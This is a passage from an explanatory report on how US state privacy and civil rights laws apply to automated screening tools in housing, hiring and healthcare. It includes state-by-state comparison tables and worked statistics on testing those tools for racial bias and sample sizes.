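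The notice could tell an applicant that software was involved, which she might otherwise never learn. But the attorney general's description includes no right to opt out, see the data or have the decision reconsidered. It also refers to "employees" when it describes the discrimination ban, although the state's employment discrimination law already covers refusals to hire.

Applicants gain more from California's new rules and Colorado's SB 26-189, both of which cover them from 1 January 2027. The law firm Proskauer notes that the Colorado statute covers state residents and anyone else whom a company doing business in Colorado evaluates for an opportunity there. A woman in Kansas who applies for a job in Denver could therefore use it.

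Proskauer also advises employers to consider using their tools in ways that don't "materially influence" decisions. That could help applicants if recruiters stop relying on the scores. But if an employer changes only its written procedures and recruiters still follow the ranking, applicants lose the protections.

### Why a tenant-screening score is usually exempt

A renter counts as a consumer when he looks for a home, but state privacy law probably doesn't cover his tenant-screening score. State privacy laws generally exempt what the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) regulates. This 1970 federal law covers companies that compile reports on people for lenders, landlords, employers and insurers, including much of the tenant-screening industry.

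In Colorado, Virginia and Minnesota, the exemption covers credit history and also data about a person's "character, general reputation, personal characteristics, or mode of living". It protects the company that sells a tenant screening report, the companies that supply data for it and the landlord who uses it. California and Connecticut have similar exemptions. A renter therefore usually can't use a state privacy law to opt out of a screening company's score, even if the company or the landlord is large.

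The exemption applies only to the extent that the FCRA regulates the activity, so it doesn't cover everything a landlord does with software. If a large landlord wrote a program that scored applicants from their application forms and its own payment records, without buying a report, the privacy law could cover that program. If the program combined the landlord's own records with a purchased report, the renter could argue that he may still opt out of the part that uses the landlord's records. Colorado makes this argument easier by requiring a company that relies on an exemption to prove that it qualifies.

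A company can also lose the exemption by using data in ways the FCRA does not authorise. The FCRA requires reasonable procedures to ensure that reports are as accurate as possible, and the screening company may have fallen short if it matched the renter to another man's eviction by name alone. The renter could then claim that this use of the record was unauthorised, so his state rights apply. The company would answer that "authorized" refers to who may obtain a report and for what purpose, not to whether the report was prepared correctly. The company's reading seems more natural, since otherwise a privacy regulator would have to decide whether the company had violated the FCRA before it could begin a case under state law.

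Court records may also be hard to correct. Minnesota's definition of personal data excludes information "lawfully made available from federal, state, or local government records", and Colorado and Virginia have similar exclusions. An eviction filing is a court record, so a landlord could refuse a renter's request to correct it, even if the landlord had found the filing himself. The renter with the mistaken filing can fairly reply that the landlord or the screening company connected him with that case, and no court record does. The renter whose own case was dismissed can't make that argument, but his score isn't a public record even if the filing behind it is.

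### What federal law gives the renter instead

A landlord who refuses an applicant or asks for a larger deposit because of a screening report must send the applicant an adverse-action notice. In the notice, the landlord must name the company that supplied the report, state that this company did not make the decision, and tell the applicant that he can get a free copy of the report within 60 days and dispute errors in it. If the landlord relied on an ordinary credit score, the notice must also include the score and the main factors that lowered it.

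The renter can then dispute the other man's filing with the screening company, which usually has 30 days to investigate. The company must correct or delete anything inaccurate or incomplete, or that it can't verify. This is a stronger remedy than asking the landlord to correct his copy, because it changes the file the next landlord will see.

The word "incomplete" also helps the renter whose eviction case a judge dismissed. A record that lists the filing without its outcome is accurate, so a request under Minnesota's right to correction would probably fail, but he can reasonably call the record incomplete. The screening company might then have to add the dismissal, although his score would still be 66 because the formula ignores how a case ended.

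The FCRA doesn't let a rental applicant object to the formula behind his score, opt out of being scored, or make the landlord reconsider once his file is correct. He may not even learn the score, because the rule on credit scores may not cover one that predicts how someone will behave as a tenant, and a screening company doesn't have to include its risk scores when it shows him his file. Minnesota's right to the reason for a decision would fill much of this gap, but it doesn't apply here because the state exempts FCRA activity.

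### Patients, insurers and health apps

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the main federal health privacy law, applies to health insurers, most healthcare providers and the companies that handle patient data for them. It restricts how they use and share patients' records. The law lets patients see their records and ask for corrections, but it doesn't let them opt out of an algorithm's prediction or demand the reasons for it.

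The patient in the rehabilitation hospital has no right to opt out of his insurer's automated decisions in any of the five states compared here. Virginia exempts the insurer because HIPAA covers it. Minnesota exempts insurance companies, and Connecticut exempts insurers and "health carriers", according to the law firm Moore & Van Allen's *Connecticut Data Privacy Act Updates Go Into Effect This Year*. Colorado exempts the patient records that the insurer and its vendors process. California exempts such records too, and its list of significant decisions doesn't include insurance.

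Minnesota's exemption for insurance companies does not cover some employers that insure their own staff, but this makes little difference because the state separately exempts the medical records that these employers' health plans would use.

The exemptions for insurers and healthcare organisations in Colorado's SB 26-189 may also deny patients a human review. In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), EPIC objects that the law exempts many of the industries likely to use automated tools for important decisions.

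The privacy laws still cover most health data that people give to companies outside the healthcare system, such as the makers of apps that track sleep, exercise or periods. People can often use the ordinary rights to see or delete this data. The opt-out from automated decisions is less useful, because an app that predicts how well someone will sleep neither provides nor denies healthcare.

A few apps come closer to making such a decision. Suppose a company offers free weight-loss coaching and uses an algorithm to choose who gets a place. A woman it rejects could argue that coaching is a healthcare service. If the company hired doctors and kept medical records, her argument would be stronger, but the records would more likely be exempt. Colorado even exempts information that HIPAA doesn't cover if a healthcare provider maintains it in the same way as exempt patient records. So the opt-out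 tends not to apply when a company's work is close to medicine.

### Do the exemptions prevent double regulation?

Francis explains that legislators included these exemptions to spare organisations overlapping and potentially conflicting duties. The concern is reasonable. A screening company has 30 days to investigate most disputes under the FCRA, while Minnesota's privacy law would allow 45 days to answer a similar request. Without an exemption, the company would need staff who knew both laws, and renters might not know which to use. A hospital could receive a request to delete records that another law requires it to keep.

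But a state can prevent direct conflicts without exempting a whole industry. Colorado's privacy law already provides that its duties do not restrict a company's ability to comply with other laws, so the hospital could keep the records. Overlapping rules would still be a burden, which is a good reason not to create a second procedure for correcting a screening report.

The FCRA already covers disputes, but it gives the renter no comparable right to an explanation of his score, so it is a much weaker reason to deny him one. A state could exempt companies only from the duties that another law already imposes. The screening company would then handle disputes under the FCRA, and the landlord would explain the decision under the state privacy law.

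An opt-out would be harder to justify for screening reports. If applicants could remove themselves whenever they liked, those with the worst payment records would gain the most, and landlords would learn less from the remaining reports. This is a serious objection to an opt-out, but it is separate from the issue of double regulation and doesn't apply to a right to reasons.

The case for exemption is strongest for health insurance. Under the Affordable Care Act, most private health plans must let patients appeal a denial of coverage, first to the plan and then to an independent reviewer. In urgent cases, the plan must decide the first appeal within 72 hours. A patient who needs three more weeks of care would gain far more from this than from Minnesota's right to contest, which has a 45-day deadline. But each appeal concerns one patient's care, so it may not reveal that an algorithm predicts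 shorter stays for one racial group than for another.

No general federal privacy law covers the data in a job application, so avoiding double regulation doesn't explain why job applicants are excluded. Discrimination law applies to hiring, but it doesn't ordinarily entitle a rejected applicant to learn how a tool ranked her. Employers can still argue that hiring belongs under employment law rather than consumer law, but that division makes sense only if employment law gives applicants similar rights. Colorado's new statute will do so, but most states' laws do not.

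### Connecticut's wider net

Of these states, Connecticut has done the most to bring smaller companies under its privacy law. Epstein Becker Green's *Connecticut Overhauls Its Data Privacy Act* calls the June 2025 amendments the most significant since the act took effect. Since 1 July 2026, the law has applied to companies that handle the data of at least 35,000 consumers, down from 100,000. It would now cover the landlord with 10,000 apartments and data on 50,000 people.

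Connecticut's law now covers companies of any size that handle sensitive data or offer personal data for sale, with an exception for sensitive data used only to complete payments. Delaware, Maryland, Montana, New Hampshire and Rhode Island also have lower thresholds for the number of consumers. But Perkins Coie's *Connecticut Pierces GLBA Veil Overhauling Its Omnibus Privacy Law*, another law firm's analysis, identifies Connecticut's as the only comprehensive law that applies to anyone who handles any resident's sensitive data.

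The amendments also added government identification numbers, including Social Security numbers, to the definition of sensitive data, so the change could affect far more landlords than the word "sensitive" suggests. A landlord with three apartments who keeps applicants' Social Security numbers now appears to be covered. An applicant may be able to opt out if the landlord uses an AI chatbot to rank the application forms, but the FCRA exemption still applies to a screening report he buys instead.

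Small health apps may be covered too. The definition of sensitive data now includes a health "disability or treatment", as Kim notes, so an app that records which medicines its users take would probably be covered even with only 500 users in the state.

Connecticut also narrowed its entity-level exemption for financial institutions. The exemption used to cover every financial institution under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, but now covers only banks, credit unions, insurers and certain investment firms, so other lenders and debt collectors have lost it. RMAI's *Member Alert Connecticut Privacy Act Amended*, a notice from a debt-collection trade association, reports that Montana made the same change from October 2025.

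This does little for borrowers who want to opt out of a lender's scoring tool, because data covered by the federal act is still exempt. A payday lender may now have to answer a request about someone's visits to its website, but its loan files will usually stay outside the law.

Another Connecticut law, SB 4, narrows what counts as publicly available information and gives people more power to delete profiles that companies build from it. According to the attorney general, both changes take effect in October 2026. They could matter to renters if companies compile profiles from court records, though a screening company would still claim the FCRA exemption.

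The table shows whether the opt-out from automated decisions in each state's privacy law applies to typical cases. California's column describes the rules that apply from 1 January 2027, which let a company offer an appeal instead of an opt-out. "Yes" means the opt-out applies if the tool and the decision meet the state's other conditions.

| Field and typical decision-maker | California | Colorado | Connecticut | Minnesota | Virginia | Why |
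|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing: landlord using a screening company's report | Usually no | Usually no | Usually no | Usually no | Usually no | The laws exempt activity that the FCRA regulates |
| Housing: landlord above the size thresholds, using its own software and records | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The landlord buys no screening report |
| Housing: landlord with three apartments, using his own software | No | No, but SB 26-189 may apply from January 2027 | Yes, if he holds sensitive data such as Social Security numbers | No | No | Only Connecticut covers anyone who handles sensitive data |
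| Employment: large employer ranking applicants | Yes, unless the hiring exception applies | No, but SB 26-189 applies from January 2027 | No, but SB 5 requires notice | No, with a possible exception for reused household data | No | Outside California, applicants are generally not "consumers" |
| Healthcare: hospital or health insurer using patient records | No | No | No | No | No | The laws exempt patient records, the organisation or both |
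| Healthcare: app outside HIPAA that decides who gets a service | Possibly, if large enough | Possibly, if large enough | Possibly, at any size if it holds sensitive data | Possibly, if large enough | Possibly, if large enough and for profit | The service may not count as healthcare |

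## Bans on discriminatory data use, and duties to assess tools for bias

Opt-outs and the right to contest take effect only when someone makes a request. Most comprehensive privacy laws also impose two duties that apply even if nobody complains. Companies must not use personal data to discriminate unlawfully, and they must assess risky profiling in writing. These duties can address a pattern across hundreds of applicants that no single renter can see. But the ban relies on civil rights law to define unlawful discrimination, and federal agencies have been narrowing their reading of that law since April 2025.

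### A clause that borrows its content

Until July 2026, Connecticut used the wording common to Washington-style laws. A controller could not process personal data "in violation of" state and federal laws "that prohibit unlawful discrimination against consumers", as the Connecticut General Assembly's 2025 act shows. The amended version keeps the ban but deals with state and federal law separately.

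The clause doesn't define discrimination, so a regulator deciding whether a landlord's software breaches it has to look at the state's fair housing law and the federal Fair Housing Act. The software breaches the clause if and only if it violates one of those laws, so the clause mainly provides a second way to enforce existing rules. It usually doesn't provide this for tenant-screening reports or, outside California, for job applicants.

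Minnesota's clause is more specific. Section 325M.16, subdivision 3, published by the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, lists disability, religion, race, color, ethnicity, national origin, familial status, lawful source of income, sex, gender, gender identity and sexual orientation. It covers housing, employment, credit, education and public accommodations (businesses open to the public). It does not mention insurance or healthcare, so a patient would have to argue that an insurer or hospital is a public accommodation.

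Even with this list, the clause forbids only processing that "unlawfully discriminates", so a regulator still has to show that the processing breaks another law. The list also omits age and marital status, which the state's main civil rights statute covers, according to the Minnesota Department of Human Rights' *Minnesota Human Rights Act*. A landlord whose software gave divorced renters lower scores might violate the civil rights statute without violating the privacy law.

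Minnesota's clause may also be narrower than the common one because it applies to processing "on the basis of" a protected characteristic. A landlord whose software rejects everyone with an eviction filing could argue that it processes data on the basis of filings, not race, even if far more Black renters than white renters have one. On that reading, the clause covers disparate treatment but not disparate impact. The state could answer that the clause also protects "a class of consumers", which suggests that the legislature was concerned with group patterns. But the landlord's reading is at least plausible, because the same statute uses "disparate impact" elsewhere but not here.

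### What happens when the borrowed law shrinks

A statute that refers to a whole body of law normally follows that law as it changes. The US Supreme Court applied this principle to a federal statute in *Jam v. International Finance Corp.* (2019), and state courts often do the same. If Congress removed disparate impact from the Fair Housing Act, the part of each state's clause that refers to federal law would narrow too, without a vote in any state legislature.

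Congress has not done that, but the executive branch has retreated from disparate-impact liability, beginning with an April 2025 executive order that aims to eliminate it "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". An agency can repeal its own regulations, but it can't repeal a statute or overrule the Supreme Court. The effect in each field therefore depends on whether the rule against disparate impact comes from a regulation, a statute or a Supreme Court decision.

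| Field | Federal law | Source of the disparate-impact rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Title VII of the Civil Rights Act | The statute itself | Employers can still be liable, but the federal agency has stopped pursuing these cases |
| Housing | Fair Housing Act | The Supreme Court's reading of the statute | The ruling stands; the housing department has proposed deleting its own rule |
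| Credit | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | A regulation, supported by lower courts | The regulation changed on 21 July 2026; lawsuits challenge the change |
| Federally funded healthcare and education | Title VI of the Civil Rights Act | Agency regulations | The health and education departments have dropped the standard |

Employment has the firmest protection because Title VII itself bans disparate impact. That ban will remain "unless the Supreme Court strikes it down or Congress intervenes", according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI. What's Next?* Enforcement is much weaker. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, dropped its pending disparate-impact cases a month after the order and cut funding to state agencies that brought similar claims, the National Law Review reports. On 30 September 2025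 it also stopped investigating complaints based solely on disparate impact, according to DCI Consulting's *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition*.

In June 2026, the Justice Department issued an opinion that the EEOC's interpretation of Title VII is unconstitutional. Employers would have a much easier defence under the department's own test, which would only require them to show that a practice is "rational, convenient or helpful" for a valid business purpose, as National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Violate Constitution* summarises it. Software that ranks everyone with a career gap last might pass because it gives the employer a conveniently shorter list of applicants. But the opinion does not have the force of law, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026).

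The evidence may also become scarcer. Since 1966, companies with at least 100 employees have had to report the sex, race and ethnicity of their staff by job category. Greene (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* that the EEOC voted 2–1 in July 2026 to propose ending that duty. The agency argued that the costs outweigh the benefits and that collecting the data might itself promote discrimination.

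In housing, the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, but it added safeguards against "abusive" claims (Nixon Peabody, *HUD Rescinds Disparate Impact Regulations*, 2026). In January, the housing department proposed deleting its rule for deciding such cases (Consumer Finance Monitor, *HUD Proposes to Remove Its Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Rule*, 2026). Nixon Peabody's title prematurely describes the rule as rescinded, and it is unclear whether the department has since made the deletion final. Even if it has, the 2015 ruling still binds the courts.

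Credit law has changed more. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's new rule "expressly eliminates" the effects test, another name for disparate impact, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Two civil society groups sued over the rule in Massachusetts on 29 October, their lawyers announced in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). A separate case in the District of Columbia also seeks to overturn it, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers disparate impact, and since 2024 judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so a state attorney general could still argue that the Act does cover it. The Fair Housing Act also covers mortgages.

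Title VI, which applies to organisations that receive federal money, is the weakest fallback. The Supreme Court has read the statute itself to ban only intentional discrimination, so the rule against disparate impact existed only in regulations. The Education Department dropped its version in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) covers a similar final rule from the health department.

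The administration's main argument is that liability for disparate impact pushes companies to make decisions based on race. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Federal Trade Commission made this argument in August when it gave up such cases. The argument has some merit, since an employer afraid of lawsuits could quietly aim for proportional numbers. But the law allows unequal results if there is a sufficient justification for them. An employer whose software marks applicants down for career gaps can stop counting the gaps for everyone, without looking at any applicant's sex.

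The direct effect of these repeals on the privacy clauses is smaller than the list suggests, because federal law has shrunk most in credit and healthcare, where state privacy laws already exempt most loan files and patient records. The indirect effect is larger, because states that relied on federal agencies to find and prosecute biased tools now have to do more of that work themselves.

### States moving the other way

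The clause's reference to state law matters more as federal agencies withdraw from disparate impact, because the clause can still cover it wherever the state's own civil rights law does. If that law bans only intentional discrimination, the clause can cover disparate impact only through whatever federal law remains.

In December 2025, New Jersey's civil rights agency adopted detailed rules on disparate impact under the state's Law Against Discrimination. The rules cover housing, lending, employment and other fields, and address automated tools. New York amended its human rights law to state expressly that a neutral employment practice can be unlawful because of its effects. Smith (2026) reports in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* that fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance in September 2026 stating that federal and state civil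 rights protections remain enforceable.

California's employment rules, in force since October 2025, are especially useful to job applicants. They apply a disparate-impact test to any computational process that "makes or facilitates employment decisions", according to the National Law Review. Unlike the state's privacy regulations, they cover the software that scored Carla, because it facilitated her recruiter's decision. They give her no right to opt out or learn her score, but her employer can be liable if the tool has an unlawful disparate impact.

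### When a company must assess its profiling

A ban helps only after someone suspects a violation, so risk assessments are supposed to make companies look for problems first. Connecticut requires an assessment for any processing that presents a "heightened risk of harm", which includes profiling with a reasonably foreseeable risk of "unlawful disparate impact" on consumers. Other triggers include a foreseeable risk of financial, physical or reputational injury, and any use of sensitive data.

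Whether a disparate impact is "reasonably" foreseeable depends on what a sensible landlord would expect, not on what a particular landlord knew, so a landlord who never tested for one can't rely on his ignorance. Even if the impact weren't reasonably foreseeable, he would probably still need an assessment, because losing an apartment to a wrong score can easily cost someone money.

Minnesota's law leaves out the word "unlawful", so a Minnesota company must assess a tool that foreseeably produces unequal results even if it believes it can justify them. This is the better design because a company would use the assessment to work out whether it has a justification. The duty also stays the same if civil rights law is narrowed.

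The assessment must weigh the profiling's benefits to the company and everyone else against the risks to consumers' rights, taking account of safeguards. Neither the Connecticut nor the Minnesota statute requires the company to calculate approval rates for different groups. A landlord could address every element by writing that his software fills apartments faster, that it may disadvantage some renters and that staff monitor it. Colorado's privacy rules also require an assessment of profiling to explain how the company evaluates the system for fairness and disparate impact, and to include the results.

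In Connecticut and Minnesota, the attorney general can demand an assessment that is relevant to an investigation. The public can't see it, because Connecticut exempts assessments from its freedom of information law and Minnesota classifies them as nonpublic. Handing one over also doesn't waive a company's legal privilege. A good reason for this secrecy is that companies will write more frankly about their tools' faults if lawyers for rejected applicants can't read the assessments. But nobody outside the company is likely to notice a worthless assessment unless the attorney general already has a reason to investigate.

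### Connecticut's impact assessment and California's filings

Connecticut has added a second document, the impact assessment, for any profiling used to make a significant decision. A company can't avoid this one by calling the risk low. It must cover:

- the purpose and intended uses of the profiling, and its benefits;
- any known or reasonably foreseeable heightened risk of harm, and what the company has done about it;
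- the main categories of data that go in, and the outputs;
- the data used to customise the tool, if any;
- the metrics used to evaluate its performance, and its known limitations;
- what the company tells people about it;
- how the company monitors it after launch.

The list doesn't name bias, but the second item covers it because the act defines heightened risk to include unlawful disparate impact. A vendor that acts as a processor must supply the information its client needs, so a landlord can't leave a section blank merely because someone else wrote the software.

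He may still leave it nearly blank because the company has to include only what is "reasonably known by or available to" it. Kim points out that it is unclear whether this requires a company to run tests to find out more. The item on metrics has the same weakness, since a company that has never measured its tool's performance has no metrics to report.

The duty covers processing activities "created or generated on or after August 1, 2026". A landlord who installed software in 2024 and still uses it to score applicants could argue that the activity began in 2024. The state could reply that each new score is a new activity. The landlord's reading fits the words "not retroactive" slightly better, but it would exempt older tools for as long as companies kept using them.

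California's privacy regulations have required risk assessments since January 2026, including for the use of automated decision-making technology in significant decisions. A company must complete one before it starts a new activity, but has until 31 December 2027 for activities that were already under way. Unlawful discrimination is among the harms it may consider. Every covered company must also file a summary with the privacy agency, beginning in April 2028, with an executive's signed statement that the information is true. The summaries will show which companies say they have done assessments, but not whether a tool is biased. The agency can then ask for the full assessments.

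### How bias testing counts as evidence

Since July 2026, Connecticut has given companies a more direct reason to test for bias. When someone alleges that a company processed data in violation of a state anti-discrimination law, evidence of "proactive anti-bias testing", or the lack of it, is relevant to the claim and to any defence. The act mentions the quality, recency and scope of the testing, its results and what the company did about them. The wording closely follows California's employment rules. The provision applies only to state anti-discrimination law, although Kim describes it as covering federal law too.

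Suppose three landlords use software that approves 90% of applicants from one racial group and 75% from another. The first tests the software, finds the gap, sets it to ignore dismissed eviction cases and tests it again. The second never tests it. The third tests it and gets a report showing the gap, but does nothing about it. The first landlord has evidence that he acted responsibly, but not a complete defence. The third is probably worst off, because his own report shows that he knew about the gap.

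A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company not to test at all. Connecticut's rule weakens that advice by making the absence of testing count too, but it doesn't specify how much weight to give testing or its absence. If courts give little weight to a lack of testing but treat a test that finds bias as an admission of discrimination, companies will still have an incentive not to test.

### Testing for racial bias without data on race

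A company that wants to test for racial bias needs to know or estimate the race of the people it scored. Racial origin is sensitive data, and Washington-style laws generally require consent to use it. Minnesota also requires a risk assessment for any use of sensitive data, including such a test. Sex is not on Minnesota's sensitive list, so a company there can test for bias against women without triggering these sensitive-data rules.

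Asking for consent can make a bias test inaccurate. Suppose a landlord's software approves 600 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 400 of 1,000 from group B, a gap of 20 percentage points. The landlord surveys applicants after the decision so that nobody can accuse him of using their answers to make it. Half of the approved applicants in each group reply. Among refused applicants, a quarter of group A reply but only a tenth of group B, who trust him less. He gets 400 replies from group A, including 300 from approved applicants, and 260 from group B, including 200 from approved applicants. The approval rates therefore appear to be 75% and 77%, which hides the original gap.

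Minnesota has no express exception for bias testing. The closest is one for "internal research to develop, improve, or repair products, services, or technology". A company has a good argument that this covers bias testing, because finding out whether a scoring tool is biased is a natural part of improving it. But the company has the burden of proving that the exception applies and that its use of the data is necessary and proportionate.

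Connecticut removed most of the doubt with an exception for finding and correcting bias in automated significant decisions. A company may use personal data for this only as far as necessary, and only if it can't find and correct the bias effectively without it. It must limit reuse of the data, control and document access to it, keep it from third parties and delete it afterwards. These conditions closely resemble those in Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act. An outside auditor who works as the company's processor would probably not count as a third party, but an independent university researcher would.

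The deletion rule makes the evidence rule harder to satisfy, because the company must destroy the data that could prove its testing was sound. The company would be wise to keep a description of its method and a table of approval rates by group, without names.

The exception also doesn't supply the data. Few landlords know their applicants' race, and federal rules generally forbid lenders to ask about it outside mortgages and a few other cases. Many analysts estimate it instead. Marc Elliott and colleagues at the research organisation RAND published the standard method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, in 2009. It starts with the share of people with a given surname who belong to each racial group, then adjusts that share according to where the person lives:

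P(race | surname, area) = P(race | surname) × P(area | race) ÷ the sum of the same product over all races

For simplicity, suppose there are only two groups, and half the people with the renter's surname are Black and half are white. Suppose also that 8 in every 10,000 of the state's Black residents live in his neighbourhood, compared with 2 in every 10,000 of its white residents. The probability that he is Black is then (0.5 × 8) ÷ (0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2), or 80%.

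This will often put an individual in the wrong group, and the errors can distort a group comparison in either direction. If the landlord assigns a random fifth of his applicants to the wrong group, each group is mixed with members of the other and the gap looks smaller. But the errors may not be random. Suppose the software approves 30% of the half of group B who live in segregated, poorer areas, and 50% of the half who live in mixed areas. A method that recognises only the first half as group B, and counts everyone else as group A, can make the gap look larger.

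| How the landlord learns applicants' race | Apparent approval rates (A / B) | Apparent gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct records for everyone | 60% / 40% | 20 |
| Voluntary survey after the decision | 75% / 77% | −2 |
| Estimates, a fifth of each group wrong at random | 56% / 44% | 12 |
| Estimates that miss group B in mixed areas | 57% / 30% | 27 |

In *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2019), Jiahao Chen, Nathan Kallus and colleagues tested ways to measure racial disparities when race has to be estimated, using mortgage applications for which they knew the applicants' race. Assigning each person to a group once the estimated probability passed a threshold generally overstated the disparity, by an amount that depended heavily on the threshold. Counting someone with an 80% probability of being Black and a 20% probability of being white as 0.8 of a Black applicant and 0.2 of a white one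 tended to understate it. A company that uses both methods can see how much its estimate depends on the method, which is more useful than a single number.

Estimating race may not avoid the consent rules either. A spreadsheet that labels each applicant as probably Black or probably white arguably contains data "revealing racial or ethnic origin", and Delaware's amendments on inferences will strengthen that argument from January 2027. In Connecticut, a regulator could also tell a landlord who holds real data on race that he didn't need it, because estimates would have let him detect the bias effectively. He could reply that the estimates might have shown a gap of 12 or 27 points when the true gap was 20.

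## Proving that a tool is biased: individual requests and lawsuits

A company that tests its own tool can compare every applicant's result, but a refused applicant who uses her privacy rights sees only her own file and, in a few states, a reason for the decision. Disparate impact is measured across groups, so the reason given to one person is usually the same whether or not the tool is biased. The renter with a score of 66 would get the same explanation even if eviction filings were equally common in every racial group.

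Sometimes an applicant may find disparate treatment without seeing anyone else's file, such as when a lender's reply lists her immigration status or her women's college among the factors. But comparing two people can mislead, because even spouses who share their money can have very different credit records. In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained publicly that Apple Card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns. New York's financial regulator collected data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state, and its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) found no unlawful discrimination against women.

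### How many people does it take?

In the lender example, the tool approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B, so the ratio of the lower rate to the higher is 0.67. Under the four-fifths guideline, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of disparate impact. Federal agencies adopted the guideline in 1978 as a rule of thumb for hiring and promotion, not as a legal definition. They allowed that a smaller difference can count if it is statistically and practically significant, and that a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers. The Justice Department's June 2026 opinion against the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines puts the guideline's future at federal agencies in doubt, though courts and states can still use the ratio.

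The ratio does not account for sample size. If a landlord accepts three of five applicants from group A and two of five from group B, the ratio is also 0.67, but one more acceptance in group B would remove the gap. The result also depends on whether one counts approvals or refusals. A tool that approves 98% of one group and 96% of the other has an approval ratio of 0.98, but it refuses the second group twice as often.

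A significance test deals with sample size by asking how often chance alone would produce a gap this large if the tool treated both groups alike. Statisticians usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a gap that really exists. The number of people needed in each group is then:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.8416 × √(pA(1 − pA) + pB(1 − pB))]² ÷ (pA − pB)²

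Here pA and pB are the two approval rates and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.8416 from the 80% power. For rates of 60% and 40%, the numerator is (1.386 + 0.583)², or about 3.88. Dividing by 0.2², which is 0.04, gives 97 people per group.

| Approval rates | Ratio | Below four-fifths? | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% (the lender's tool) | 0.67 | Yes | 97 |
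| 90% / 70% (the career-gap example) | 0.78 | Yes | 62 |
| 90% / 75% (the eviction-filing example) | 0.83 | No | 100 |
| 98% / 96% | 0.98 | No | 1,141 |
| 50% / 45% | 0.90 | No | 1,565 |

The eviction formula passes the four-fifths guideline even though 100 renters from each group would probably be enough to detect its effect. Smaller gaps are much harder to detect, since halving the gap roughly quadruples the sample size needed. If a lender is large enough, thousands of people could still be denied loans because of a five-point gap.

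### Why refusals are not enough

The formula assumes random samples of everyone who applied, which individual requests don't produce. Colorado's new notices will go only to people who get an adverse outcome. Minnesota and California also let approved applicants ask about a decision, but someone who was approved for an apartment has little reason to ask.

Suppose a tenants' group somehow collects all 1,000 refusals from one landlord's tool, and finds that 400 went to members of group A and 600 to members of group B. The tool might have received 1,000 applications from each group and approved 60% and 40%. Or it might have received 800 from group A and 1,200 from group B, and approved exactly half of each. The refusals look the same in both cases. To tell them apart, the tenants' group would need two more figures:

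P(refused | B) = P(B | refused) × P(refused) ÷ P(B)

The first term on the right comes from the refusals and is 0.6. Suppose the overall refusal rate is 0.5. If half the applicants belong to group B, the group's refusal rate is 60%, but if three-fifths do, it is 50%. The landlord could disclose the overall refusal rate and group B's share of applicants without revealing anyone's file, but none of the individual rights entitles an applicant to those figures.

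In practice the tenants' group would see only some of the refusals, and these would not be a random sample. Suppose a fair tool refuses 500 people from each group. If 5% of those in group A ask why, and 10% of those in group B do because they have heard rumours about the tool, the tenants' group will receive 25 files from A and 50 from B, and the tool will appear to refuse group B twice as often.

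Refusals are more useful for working out the rule itself. A few files with their scores can reveal a simple points formula, even if all of them were refusals. The tenants' group could then apply the formula to public statistics on debt and eviction filings by race and estimate how many people of each race would pass. This method would be much less reliable for a model with hundreds of inputs, which may work quite differently on the files of people it approves.

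### Pooling requests

A union or tenants' group could avoid most of the selection problem by signing people up before they apply and having all of them send requests, whatever the outcome. Members could also state their own race, so the group wouldn't have to estimate it from surnames and addresses, as many companies do. In *Bottom-up Data Trusts* (2019), Sylvie Delacroix and Neil Lawrence proposed a more formal version, in which trustees with a legal duty to the members manage their data rights.

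The main obstacle is getting enough applicants. If a tenants' union has 2,000 members and a tenth of them apply each year to landlords who use the same tool, it could have 100 applicants from each of two groups, just enough to detect a gap of 60% against 40%. If half of those applicants never send the request, the chance of detecting that gap falls to about 50%. Detecting a gap of 50% against 45% would take more than 31,000 members, even if every applicant sent the request.

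Drivers in Europe have shown that pooled requests can work. Supported by the App Drivers and Couriers Union and the non-profit Worker Info Exchange, Uber and Ola drivers used the GDPR to ask how software set their pay, allocated their jobs and flagged them for fraud. The companies objected, partly on trade secrecy grounds. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely sided with the drivers and ordered the companies to disclose much more. That October, a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for not fully complying with the ruling in the cases of drivers it had dismissed.

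Researchers then used such requests to study pay. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), Reuben Binns and colleagues analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers in the United Kingdom. After Uber introduced dynamic pricing, its median share of the fare rose from 25% to 29%, and drivers earned less per hour. The drivers were volunteers and the study was about pay in general, so it isn't evidence of racial bias. But it shows that a few hundred files can contain a lot of evidence when each one records thousands of outcomes, while an apartment applicant's file usually records only one.

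A German campaign came closer to the renter's situation. In 2018 the OpenSCHUFA project asked people to request their reports from SCHUFA, the country's main credit bureau, and donate them, and a few thousand did. Journalists found that some donors had poor scores despite having no missed payments on file. But the donors were not a representative sample, so the project couldn't measure how SCHUFA treated different groups.

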